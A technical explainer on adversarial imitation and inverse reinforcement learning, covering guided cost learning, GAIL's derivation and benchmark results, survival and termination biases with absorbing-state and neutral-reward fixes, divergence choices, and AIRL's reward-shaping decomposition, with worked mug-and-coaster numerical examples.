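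We can estimate an average from samples of the right distribution, without computing the whole sum, and the entropy identity shows that a fully trained policy provides those samples. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies the same gradient to language models, with the policy's answers as the negative term. But fully training a policy after every change in the reward is the compute-heavy inner loop that Ho and Ermon criticised, so a practical method has to use a partly trained policy.

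### Guided cost learning

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) alternates between improving the reward and improving the policy. (A cost is a reward with its sign reversed.) Each round runs the current policy on the robot, adds the new trajectories to a store of all earlier ones, and updates the reward using demonstrations and stored trajectories. It then improves the policy under the new reward, with an entropy bonus and a limit on how much the policy may change in one round.

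The policy's trajectory distribution q generally differs from the model's p, so the algorithm gives each sampled trajectory an *importance weight* of

w(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / q(τ),

and divides by the sum of the weights. A trajectory that the policy produces too rarely counts for more, and one it produces too often counts for less. If the policy is already optimal for the current reward, all the weights are equal and the estimate is a plain average. For the stored trajectories, q is the average density of all the policies that contributed to the store.

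In the three-trajectory example, weighting corrects for sampling the negatives uniformly. After the first update, the weights for A, B and C are in the ratio 1.59 to 0.79 to 0.79, which recovers the model's probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The updates then stop at ln 8, as they should. So in principle, negatives can come from any distribution that covers all the trajectories and has a known density.

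In practice, the weights become erratic when the policy rarely samples the trajectories that the current reward favours. Suppose the current reward gives A a probability of 0.8, but the policy produces A only once in 1,000 attempts. If the weights are scaled to average 1, A has a weight of 800, while B and C have weights of about 0.2. About 90% of batches of 100 samples contain no A, so the estimate of its probability is 0 and the update raises its reward further. With a single A in the batch, the estimate is about 0.98, so hardly any batch gives an estimate near the true value of 0.8. Adaptive sampling reduces this variance by moving the policy towards trajectories that the current reward favours.

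Finn, Levine and Abbeel also add the demonstrations to the sampled trajectories. Without them, the training objective often became unbounded on small batches. The demonstrations' density is unknown, so the algorithm fits a Gaussian distribution to them. In a simple simulation with a known answer, this approximation raised the divergence from the true trajectory distribution only from 231 to 273 nats, summed over 100 time steps. Dropping the weights recovered roughly the right average path but with far too much variation around it, while dropping the entropy bonus produced no variation.

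The main test used a real PR2 robot and two tasks. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times by moving the robot's arm. The robot had to place a plate gently in one slot of a dish rack, or pour almonds from one cup into another that it located with a camera. Finn, Levine and Abbeel compared their method with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier method that also uses weighted samples but draws them all from one fixed distribution. Here that distribution came from a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration. The pouring scores are the percentage of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

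| Task and reward model | Fixed sampling | Guided cost learning | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, simpler reward | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

The sample counts can't explain the difference. For the plate, fixed sampling used 100 trajectories to learn the reward and guided cost learning used 90. For the almonds, the figures were 150 per cup position against 75 and 130. Both methods used the same type of network and the same penalties against irregular rewards. In simulation, giving the earlier methods more samples generally didn't help, because the extra samples came from the same distribution. This is good evidence for adaptive sampling, although it comes from one robot and two tasks.

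The 34% in the last column reflects a limit of the method. The negatives covered only the regions the policy visited during training, so a new policy starting elsewhere could reach states where the reward was wrong. The policy trained alongside the reward did much better because its own samples kept correcting the reward in the regions it reached.

### The same optimisation as a generative adversarial network

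Guided cost learning has no classifier, and its weighted averages look little like a contest between a generator and a discriminator. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, prove that the two are the same optimisation if the discriminator receives the policy's density. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio p/(p + q), where p is now the expert's density over trajectories and q the policy's. Since q is known, Finn, Christiano and colleagues let the network learn only the expert's part:

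D(τ) = p̃(τ) / (p̃(τ) + q(τ)), with p̃(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z.

The log-odds are then R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). An implementation subtracts log q(τ) from the network's output before applying the sigmoid, and trains log Z as an extra parameter. VICE's discriminator has this form for single state-action pairs.

The proof has three parts:

1. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss equals the importance-sampling estimate of the normalising constant.
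2. With that Z, the discriminator's gradient equals the gradient that guided cost learning estimates.
3. The policy's loss equals its expected cost minus its entropy, plus a constant.

The second part follows from the usual classification objective. A demonstration changes the parameters in proportion to (1 − D)∇R, and a policy sample in proportion to −D∇R. Adding the averages and rearranging gives

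E_expert[∇R] − (E_expert[D∇R] + E_policy[D∇R]).

The first average is the positive term of the maximum entropy gradient. The bracket estimates the negative term from an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, in which each trajectory has an importance weight of 2D. Because D is a probability, no weight can exceed 2. In the earlier example, where the policy almost never produced A, A's weight falls from 800 to just under 2 because half of the mixture now comes from the expert. The coverage problem remains for high-reward trajectories that appear in neither source.

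The log-ratio reward, log D − log(1 − D), here equals R − log Z − log q. Its average over the policy's samples is the expected value of R plus the policy's entropy, minus log Z. The reward therefore includes the entropy bonus that the theory requires, without a separate term.

The equivalence holds for the estimated gradient, which can differ from the exact one. The weights require the expert's density, which is unknown, so the estimate uses the current model's density instead. At the start of the three-trajectory example, the discriminator's gradient is 0.233 for A and −0.117 for B and C, half the exact values. The difference disappears as the model approaches the expert, and both procedures stop at the same rewards. This is true even with uniform negatives, because the discriminator's gradient is zero when p̃ = p, whatever q is. Noise-contrastive estimation can therefore use a fixed noise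 distribution, whereas following the unweighted gradient would make the rewards grow without limit.

### What the equivalence assumes

The proof requires a policy whose density one can compute. For a robot or a language model, this means multiplying the probabilities of the chosen actions. The probabilities of the environment's responses appear in both p̃ and q, so they cancel from the ratio and can remain unknown. The discriminator must also be flexible enough to represent the expert's distribution, and Z must be at its best value. Even then, the result concerns losses and gradients, and doesn't guarantee that alternating updates will converge. Finn, Christiano and colleagues suggest that training may become more stable because the best reward function no longer changes with the policy, but they don't test this experimentally.

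If the policy's density is available, one could maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations directly, which is behavioural cloning. Finn, Christiano and colleagues raise this objection and reply that a policy is often too simple to represent everything the expert does. Suppose half the demonstrations carry the mug to the left of a bottle and half to the right, and the policy can represent only one bell-shaped spread of paths. Maximum likelihood centres the spread between the two groups, so the mug hits the bottle. A flexible reward function can give high scores to both sides and a low score to the middle. A policy trained on that reward settles on one side, so its behaviour is less varied than the expert's but still gets the mug past the bottle.

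### What is lost without the density

Without the policy's density q, the discriminator's log-odds depend on both the expert's preferences and the policy's current behaviour. In the three-trajectory example, once the policy matches the expert, the log-odds are 0 for A, B and C, so training a new policy on them would not favour A. If the discriminator is given q, R − log Z at the same point is −0.22 for A and −2.30 for B and C, so A's reward is still higher by 2.08.

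The estimate of the normalising constant, Z, can also be biased. Kim and Bengio's 2016 image-generation method trains a similar model without the generator's density, so it can't compute importance weights. According to Finn, Christiano and colleagues, its estimate of Z is biased until the generator samples correctly from the model.

Ho and Ermon's GAIL uses an ordinary discriminator even though its policy's action probabilities are available. Finn, Christiano and colleagues conclude that GAIL's reward remains implicit in the discriminator and that only the policy is worth keeping. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) also notes that Ho and Ermon deliberately skip recovering a reward and don't analyse the one their method learns.

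## The GAIL algorithm and the reward it gives the policy

Researchers often judge a learned reward only by the policy it produces, so Ho and Ermon worked out which policy that would be and looked for a way to find it directly instead of recovering a reward. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning leads to a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. GAIL searches for this policy with a classifier and converts the classifier's output into a reward. The choice of conversion can decide whether a robot puts the mug down or hovers over the coaster until time runs out.

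### Inverse reinforcement learning as occupancy matching

In terms of costs, or negative rewards, inverse reinforcement learning looks for the function c(s, a) that maximises

min over π of (E_π[c] − H(π)) − E_expert[c] − ψ(c).

Here E is the expected discounted total, H(π) is the policy's entropy, and ψ, the *regulariser*, is a penalty on the cost function. The minimum is the best policy's expected cost minus a bonus for randomness. The search therefore favours cost functions under which no policy does much better than the expert.

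Ho and Ermon prove that reinforcement learning on the resulting cost produces the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_policy − ρ_expert) − H(π),

where ψ*(d) is the largest value of Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) − ψ(c) over all cost functions. In the proof, the choice of cost and the choice of policy are two sides of one optimisation problem with a saddle point, so solving for the policy directly gives the same answer as solving for the cost first. The regulariser determines how the algorithm measures a mismatch between the two occupancy measures.

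In the earlier two-state example, the novice's discounted count for holding the mug was 1.875 and the expert's was 0.3125. If holding has cost c and everything else has cost zero, the novice's discounted total cost is 1.5625c higher than the expert's. A constant ψ puts no penalty on the cost function, so c can grow without limit, and so can the measured mismatch. The mismatch stays finite only if the policy matches the expert's occupancy exactly. This requirement fails with a small sample of demonstrations and imposes one constraint for every state-action pair.

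Another choice is to allow only costs that are weighted sums of given features, with a limit on the size of the weights. The mismatch is then the distance between the policy's average features and the expert's, the criterion Abbeel and Ng used in 2004. This works in large environments, but it can fail to imitate the expert if no weighted sum of the features explains what the expert does.

### The regulariser that leads to a classifier

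Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allows almost any cost function without demanding an exact match. Theirs requires every cost to be negative, so every reward r is positive, and its penalty is the average of r − log(1 − e^(−r)) over the expert's data. The quantity to maximise, apart from the policy's entropy, is then

−E_policy[r] + E_expert[r] − E_expert[r − log(1 − e^(−r))].

The two plain r terms for the expert cancel. Any positive reward can be written as r = −log(1 − D) for some D between 0 and 1, and substituting this leaves

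E_policy[log(1 − D)] + E_expert[log D].

This is the usual objective for training a discriminator. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so their formulas swap D and 1 − D.) Raising the expert's reward now helps less and less, because log D can't rise above zero.

The best possible value of this objective measures the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between policy and expert, which is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their average. It is zero only if the distributions are identical and stays finite even if they have no samples in common.

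The mug example shows how a classifier can estimate the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With the occupancy shares from the earlier table, the best discriminator outputs 0.6 for lowering and resting and 1/7 for holding, and its objective is −1.231. A classifier that outputs 1/2 for everything scores −2 log 2, or −1.386. The difference, 0.155, is the divergence. In a large environment nobody can list the shares, but a neural network trained on samples from the expert and the policy can approximate the divergence.

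### The training loop

GAIL starts with a set of demonstrations, a randomly initialised policy and a randomly initialised discriminator. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator by a gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, with the demonstrations as positives and the new records as negatives.
3. Give every recorded state-action pair the reward −log(1 − D).
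4. Update the policy to earn more of this reward over the rest of the episode.

A training algorithm can compute how each parameter of an image-generating network affects the classifier's output, since every step from parameter to pixel is a known calculation. A robot's actions, however, affect later states through physics that GAIL can't differentiate, so it treats the classifier's output as an ordinary reward and estimates by trial and error which actions lead to more of it. The policy step averages ∇log π(a | s) × Q(s, a) over the records, where Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards.

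For the novice with the mug, the reward is 0.92 for lowering and for each step on the coaster, and 0.15 for holding. With a discount factor of 0.8, Q is 4.58 for lowering and 2.68 for holding, so the update makes lowering more likely. Q depends on the states an action leads to, whereas cloning scores each action only against the expert's action in the same state.

For the policy step, Ho and Ermon use *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy's action probabilities can change in one update. This limit protects the policy from noisy gradient estimates and keeps it near the behaviour the discriminator has just trained on. The entropy bonus from the derivation is optional in practice, and they set its weight to zero on eight of their nine tasks.

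### What the 2016 experiments found

The nine tasks were all simulated. Three were small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and a fourth was Reacher, in which a simple arm reaches for a point. The other five were running or walking tasks, with bodies ranging from the one-legged Hopper to a humanoid with 376 numbers in its state. The experts were policies that TRPO had trained on each task's true reward. Each demonstration supplied only about 50 state-action pairs.

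The table compares GAIL with behavioural cloning and with a method, labelled "linear costs", that matches average features. GAIL and the feature-matching method used the same policy network and the same amount of practice. Scores are average returns under the task's true reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Linear costs | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
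| Hopper | 25 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,561 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 |
| Walker | 25 | 6,717 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 6,832 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,052 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 25 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 |
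| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | Not reported | −67.2 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.1 | −4.8 | Not reported | −8.3 |

GAIL's advantage over cloning was largest with few demonstrations. GAIL and the linear-cost method both train the policy in the environment, and they differ mainly in how they measure the mismatch between the policy and the expert. The linear-cost method, which matches average features, was good enough for Hopper but did worse than random actions on Ant. This supports Ho and Ermon's case for a more flexible cost function.

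Reacher was the exception. With four demonstrations, adding a small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score from −67 to −32, still well below behavioural cloning's −11.

GAIL's advantage over cloning may be smaller or less certain than it looks in these experiments. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, explain that Ho and Ermon kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make imitation harder, and that cloning competes with GAIL when it gets the full recordings. The scores for the running and walking tasks also don't show how much results vary between training runs. Cloning scored 5,947 on Walker with 11 demonstrations but only 1,264 with 18, so the variation may be large. One of Ho and Ermon's reviewers asked for error bars over random initialisations for this reason.

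GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. The small control tasks took 1.5 million steps each, Reacher 10 million, the four simpler bodies 25 million and the humanoid 75 million. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. In VICE-RAQ's experiments, a real robot learned to push a mug in 6,200 steps, which took 90 minutes. At that pace, 25 million steps would take about 250 days. Kostrikov and colleagues' Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) algorithm later cut the number of steps needed by an average factor of 10 by reusing old experience.

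### Three ways to turn D into a reward

Ho and Ermon's derivation gives the reward −log(1 − D), which is always positive. Many implementations use log D instead, which is always negative, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses the log-ratio, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. All three increase with D, so they rank individual state-action pairs in the same order, but they can rank whole episodes differently because a longer episode adds up more rewards. The table shows the total undiscounted reward from ten extra steps if D has the same value at each step.

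| D at each step | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +3.6 | −12.0 | −8.5 |
| 0.5 | +6.9 | −6.9 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +12.0 | −3.6 | +8.5 |

At D = 0.3, the discriminator classifies the behaviour as more typical of the policy than of the expert. Under −log(1 − D), ten more steps of this behaviour still add 3.6 to the total reward, so the agent benefits from keeping the episode going. This is *survival bias*. Under log D, the same steps reduce the total reward by 12.0, and even ten steps with D = 0.7 reduce it by 3.6. The agent can avoid these penalties by ending the episode, which is *termination bias*.

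The theory doesn't account for this problem because it assumes episodes never end. In an endless episode the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so adding a constant to every reward changes all policies' returns by the same amount. Most implementations give zero reward after an episode ends, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

Kostrikov and colleagues show that survival bias can make imitation fail even with an optimal discriminator. In their example, each episode starts in state 1 and ends at the goal, which the expert reaches through state 2. Suppose the policy goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The optimal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the move back, which the expert never makes. If the reward is −log(1 − D), these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With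 a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more because the move back has no penalty and lets the agent collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 again.

Survival bias helps on tasks where the agent should stay upright. In one test by Kostrikov and colleagues, Hopper's episodes ended when the body fell, and an untrained discriminator output 0.5 for everything. The policy therefore received a reward of 0.69 per step whatever it did, with no information from the demonstrations. It still reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning. So a good score on such a task is weak evidence that the discriminator has learned what the expert does. But survival bias can't explain all of GAIL's success. GAIL reached the expert's score on HalfCheetah with four demonstrations, and the policy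 can't gain reward there by surviving longer because episodes have a fixed length.

The bias was harmful in tasks that a simulated robot arm had to finish quickly. The arm had to reach for one of three blocks or push one block next to another, and people supplied 600 demonstrations with a virtual-reality controller. With the reward −log(1 − D), the policy completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour.

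### Absorbing states

Kostrikov and colleagues remove the bias by learning a reward for the period after an episode ends. At that point the agent enters an *absorbing state*, an artificial state in which every action leads back to the same state. The algorithm adds this state to both the demonstrations and the policy's records, with an extra discriminator input that marks the episode as over. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert tends to end episodes or avoid ending them.

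With this addition, every episode is formally endless again, as the theory requires. The total reward from the last real step T onwards is

r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing) / (1 − γ).

Suppose D is 1/2 everywhere, the reward is −log(1 − D), and γ is 0.99. Staying active forever earns a return of 69.3. Without an absorbing state, stopping after one more step earns only 0.69, so the reward favours continuing. With an absorbing state, stopping also earns 69.3, so the reward favours neither. The absorbing state's reward drops if the policy falls over and the expert never does, because the state then appears only among the negatives. If the expert finishes sooner than the policy, the state is more common among the positives and its reward rises.

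On the robot-arm tasks where the biased reward had failed, DAC quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues also recommend using absorbing states with the log-ratio. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the expert's, so D is low and the log-ratio is negative at nearly every step. A policy that can't yet imitate the expert may then learn to end the episode early, which on Hopper means falling over.

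With γ = 0.99, the formula above gives the learned reward for the absorbing state 99 times the weight of the last real step's reward, so an error of 0.1 in the absorbing state's reward changes the value of ending the episode by 9.9. Kostrikov and colleagues found the formula much less stable in practice than letting the algorithm learn the value of the absorbing state from repeated transitions.

### Neutral rewards

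Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, point out another difficulty, which is that all endings lead to the same absorbing state, whether the agent has reached the goal or fallen into lava. If the expert's episodes always end, the absorbing state may have a high reward, and a policy can collect most of it by ending the episode the wrong way. The discriminator can still penalise the last wrong action, but the penalty applies only once.

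They instead leave the environment unchanged and use the log-ratio, which they call a *neutral reward* because it can be positive or negative. They argue for it using an idealised discriminator that gives a reward of R for every expert action. Suppose an agent is one step from finishing but can keep alternating between wrong and right actions instead. If wrong actions earn 0, as they nearly do under −log(1 − D), alternating forever earns γR/(1 − γ²), which exceeds the R for finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62. At γ = 0.99, alternating earns almost 50 times as much as finishing. If wrong actions earn −R, alternating forever earns −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is always better.

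The experiments used five small grid worlds. In Empty the agent only had to reach a goal, and in DoorKey it first had to fetch a key and open a door. In the other three, an episode could end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red one counted as success. In RedBlueDoors the agent had to open a red door before a blue one, and in DistShift it had to reach a goal without touching lava. Every method received 1,000 expert episodes of about 10 steps each. The percentages are success rates over 20 attempts by each of three trained policies.

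| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC with absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Log-ratio | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Policies trained with the reward −log(1 − D) failed every task, running until the time limit even though the discriminator had about 10,000 expert steps to learn from. A policy trained with a constant negative reward had no information about the expert, but termination bias alone led it to solve Empty every time and DistShift in about two thirds of attempts.

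The evidence for preferring the log-ratio to log D is weaker. The gap is widest on DistShift, where it is about seven of 60 attempts, from only three training runs per method. The result for absorbing states also calls for some caution, because Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of DAC and left out the reuse of old experience, which was central to the original.

The idealised argument also assumes that the agent can already perform the expert's actions and collect +R for them. A beginner with D = 0.3 at every step loses 0.85 per step under the log-ratio, so it can still stop the loss by ending the episode. None of the five grid worlds rewards the agent for staying alive, so they don't test the case that Kostrikov and colleagues were worried about. On tasks with a goal, the main cause of the trouble is that the reward always has the same sign. The log-ratio removes that problem, but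 only something like an absorbing state corrects how reward is counted when an episode ends.

### The divergence behind each reward

The choice of reward also changes which imperfect imitation the policy settles for. Write p for the expert's occupancy share of a state-action pair and q for the policy's. With the best possible discriminator, the log-ratio reward is log(p/q), and its average over the policy's own samples is

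Σ q log(p/q) = −KL(q, p).

Maximising this reward therefore minimises KL(q, p). This is called the *reverse* Kullback–Leibler divergence because it averages over the policy's samples rather than the expert's. The novice with the mug has an average reward of −0.42, and a policy that matches the expert has the maximum, 0.

In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) generalise this result. Their method, f-MAX, derives a discriminator objective and a matching policy reward from almost any divergence in a broad family. They prove that the policy reaches the expert's occupancy if the discriminator is optimal at every round. Reverse KL gives the log-ratio used in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and Jensen–Shannon gives GAIL.

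When GAIL's reward is written as log D, a policy step reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an equal mixture of policy and expert to the expert. The gradient of the Jensen–Shannon divergence corresponds to a different reward, −log(1 − D). Both divergences are zero when the policy matches the expert exactly, so the difference matters only when the policy can't match it.

In the earlier bottle example, the expert passes the bottle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. One policy always goes left. Another goes left a quarter of the time, right a quarter of the time, and into the bottle half the time.

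| Policy | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.69 | 0.43 | Infinite |
| 25% left, 50% middle, 25% right | Infinite | 0.43 | 0.69 |

Reverse KL penalises behaviour that the expert never shows, so it prefers the policy that always goes left. Forward KL, which averages over the expert's samples, penalises missing any of the expert's behaviour, so it prefers the policy that hits the bottle. Jensen–Shannon rates the two equally. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue that for many tasks it is enough to copy one of the expert's ways of doing the task. They report that cloning and GAIL often blend the different ways incorrectly, so they recommend reverse KL.

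Behavioural cloning also minimises a forward KL divergence, but only over actions in states the expert visited. The forward KL between full occupancy measures is exactly the sum of a state term, for how often each state occurs, and an action term, for the actions taken there. For the novice, the total of 0.268 consists of 0.131 for states and 0.137 for actions, and cloning minimises only the action term. Reducing that term to zero would make the states match as well, but if some error remains, cloning's objective doesn't measure its effect on later states.

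Ghasemipour and colleagues asked whether adversarial methods beat cloning because they match states or because they use a different divergence. They built FAIRL, an adversarial method meant to minimise forward KL over states and actions together. Its reward is −(p/q) log(p/q), which averages to −KL(p, q) over the policy's samples. From experiments on simulated bodies, they conclude that matching the expert's states contributes most to the advantage.

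The conclusion fits the earlier results on small errors, but FAIRL is an imperfect way to test it. The average of its reward equals the divergence only if the ratio p/q is recalculated for each policy, while a policy step treats the reward as fixed. In the mug example, the fixed reward is −0.61 for lowering and resting and +0.30 for holding, which would train the novice to hold the mug for longer. The log-ratio reward doesn't have this problem, because its gradient with the reward held fixed matches the gradient of reverse KL.

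### How errors grow with the length of the task

Matching states as well as actions also changes how imitation errors add up over a long task. Assume that the true reward lies between 0 and 1 at every step, and call 1/(1 − γ) the *effective horizon*, the number of steps that count after discounting. Suppose that a policy's occupancy shares differ from the expert's by ε in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Because the return is the sum of occupancy times reward, the policy's return can fall short of the expert's by at most

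ε / (1 − γ).

This bound is linear in the horizon. The novice's shares differ from the expert's by 0.3125 and the effective horizon is 5, so the bound is 1.56. The novice's actual shortfall is 1.25 under the reward for having the mug on the coaster.

For behavioural cloning, let ε be the probability of a wrong action in the states that the expert visits. The discounted counterpart of the T²ε bound is then

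ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the bound is 1 for occupancy matching and 100 for cloning. The largest possible value is 100, so the cloning bound is uninformative.

The two ε's measure different things, so these numbers don't prove that GAIL makes fewer errors. A cloned policy with 1% wrong actions may have an occupancy mismatch close to 100%. Occupancy matching has a linear bound because its ε already includes the consequences of early mistakes. GAIL has to practise in the environment to observe and reduce those consequences. Ho and Ermon say informally that compounding error is not an issue for methods that compare whole trajectories.

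The bound also depends on how small ε can become in practice. The total variation is at most the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence in Ho and Ermon's definition, so guaranteeing ε = 1% through the classifier requires a divergence of 0.0001 or less. A classifier may easily misestimate a divergence this small from a few demonstrations. In a continuous space, a finite sample also never matches the expert's full distribution, however good the policy is.

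A weaker guarantee is more realistic. Suppose that, for every function the discriminator network can represent, the average under the policy is within δ of the average under the expert. If the true reward is one of those functions, the policy's return is within δ/(1 − γ) of the expert's. This bound is still linear in the horizon, and a finite set of demonstrations can support it if the network is not too flexible. The bound assumes that training has found such a policy, which alternating updates of two neural networks don't guarantee.

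Cloning can do better than its quadratic bound even where mistakes are hard to recover from, because longer demonstrations contain more recorded actions. If the error rate ε falls in proportion to the number of recorded actions, then N demonstrations of T steps give ε = C/(NT) for a constant C. The bound T²ε becomes CT/N, which grows only linearly with the length of the task. Linear growth requires a policy that applies what it learns at one step to all the others, and recordings that keep every step. Ho and Ermon's demonstrations kept one step in twenty, which may partly explain why cloning did so badly on them.

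## When the learned reward can be reused

A policy trained on one robot arm may be useless on an arm with different joints. A reward for having the mug on the coaster would still apply, and the new arm could use it to learn its own movements. GAIL doesn't produce a reusable reward like this, even when the imitation succeeds. Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every state-action pair they visit. On those pairs, the reward −log(1 − D) is always 0.69 and the log-ratio is always 0, so a new policy would receive as much per step for gripping the mug forever as for putting it down. In states that neither the policy nor the expert visits, the discriminator's output is unreliable.

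With an entropy bonus, the policy ends up somewhat more random than the expert, and small differences in D remain to offset the bonus. But Ho and Ermon set the bonus to zero on most of their tasks.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) changes the discriminator so that part of it remains informative after the policy matches the expert. The method is called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL).

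### What remains when D is 1/2

AIRL's discriminator is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Here f is a neural network and π is the current policy. This is the discriminator from the equivalence with generative adversarial networks, applied to single steps instead of whole trajectories. Whole trajectories worked badly in practice, and Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator that classifies them overfits easily. On a running task for a simulated four-legged ant, the trajectory version reached an average return of 461, compared with 1,239 for the single-step version and 1,538 for the expert.

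Since 1 − D equals π / (exp(f) + π), the log-ratio reward simplifies to

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

As before, the −log π term acts as an entropy bonus. D is 1/2 when exp(f) equals π(a | s), and at that point π is the expert's policy π_E, so

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s).

In the two-state mug example, the expert lowers the mug with probability 3/4, so at equilibrium f is −0.29 for lowering, −1.39 for holding and 0 for resting on the coaster. The log-ratio is zero for all three, but f is still higher for lowering than for holding.

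Before equilibrium, f also depends on where the policy spends its time. If d(s) is the share of time spent in state s, the best possible f is

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log(d_E(s) / d_π(s)).

The novice has the mug in the gripper 50% of the time, while the expert has it there 25% of the time. As a result, f is 0.69 too low when the mug is in the gripper and 0.41 too high when it is on the coaster. These errors disappear as the policy's behaviour approaches the expert's, so a saved f is reliable only if the policy already nearly matches the expert.

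Even then, log π_E is a poor reward for a different robot. It is the expert's *advantage*, which measures how good each action is compared with the expert's usual behaviour in the training environment. It favours the expert's actions, which may not reach the goal when the environment changes.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of change to a reward never alters which policy is optimal. Choose any number Φ(s), the *potential*, for each state, and add

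γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s'. Over an episode, each potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next with the same discount weight. Everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. If the environment's dynamics are unknown, this is the only kind of added term with such a guarantee. Demonstrations in one environment therefore can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, unless something restricts the form of the reward.

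Suppose the robot can swing its arm left, which puts the mug on the coaster, or right, which jams the arm against a box. Both outcomes are permanent. The true reward is 1 for each step on the coaster and γ is 0.8, so the best possible future return is 5 from the coaster, 4 from the start and 0 from the jam. The table uses these returns as potentials.

| Step | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
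|---|---|---|---|
| Swing left, to the coaster | 0 | 0.8 × 5 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
| Swing right, into the box | 0 | 0.8 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |
| Stay on the coaster | 1 | 0.8 × 5 − 5 = −1 | 0 |
| Stay jammed | 0 | 0.8 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Swinging left earns 4 in total under the true reward and 0 under the shaped one. Swinging right earns 0 under the true reward and −4 under the shaped one, so left is better by 4 in both cases.

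Now somebody swaps the box and the coaster. A network that has learned the shaped reward as a function of state and action still gives 0 for swinging left, which now jams the arm, and −4 for swinging right, which now reaches the coaster. A new policy trained on this reward therefore learns to jam the arm. The shaping does harm because the network has attached it to the action, and it would still cancel if the network computed it from the state that actually follows.

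### Separating the goal from the shaping

AIRL's full discriminator also receives the next state s', and its f has two parts:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here g is the reward to keep, and h is a learned potential that accounts for the shaping. The training loop is the same as GAIL's, with the log-ratio as the policy's reward.

The mug example shows how the split works. Suppose the expert maximises a state-only reward plus entropy. With a reward of 0 in the gripper state, the coaster reward that leads the expert to lower the mug exactly 3/4 of the time is 1.66 per step. The expert's expected future totals, entropy included, are then 6.93 from the gripper state and 8.30 from the coaster. With these totals as h and the true reward as g, the formula gives the right f for every action:

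- Lower: 0 + 0.8 × 8.30 − 6.93 = −0.29
- Hold: 0 + 0.8 × 6.93 − 6.93 = −1.39
- Rest: 1.66 + 0.8 × 8.30 − 8.30 = 0

Only this g fits, except that the same constant can be added to both states. Lowering and holding start in the same state, so they share g, and the gap of 1.10 between their f values must come from h. That gap determines the difference between the two values of h, which in turn determines the difference of 1.66 between the two values of g.

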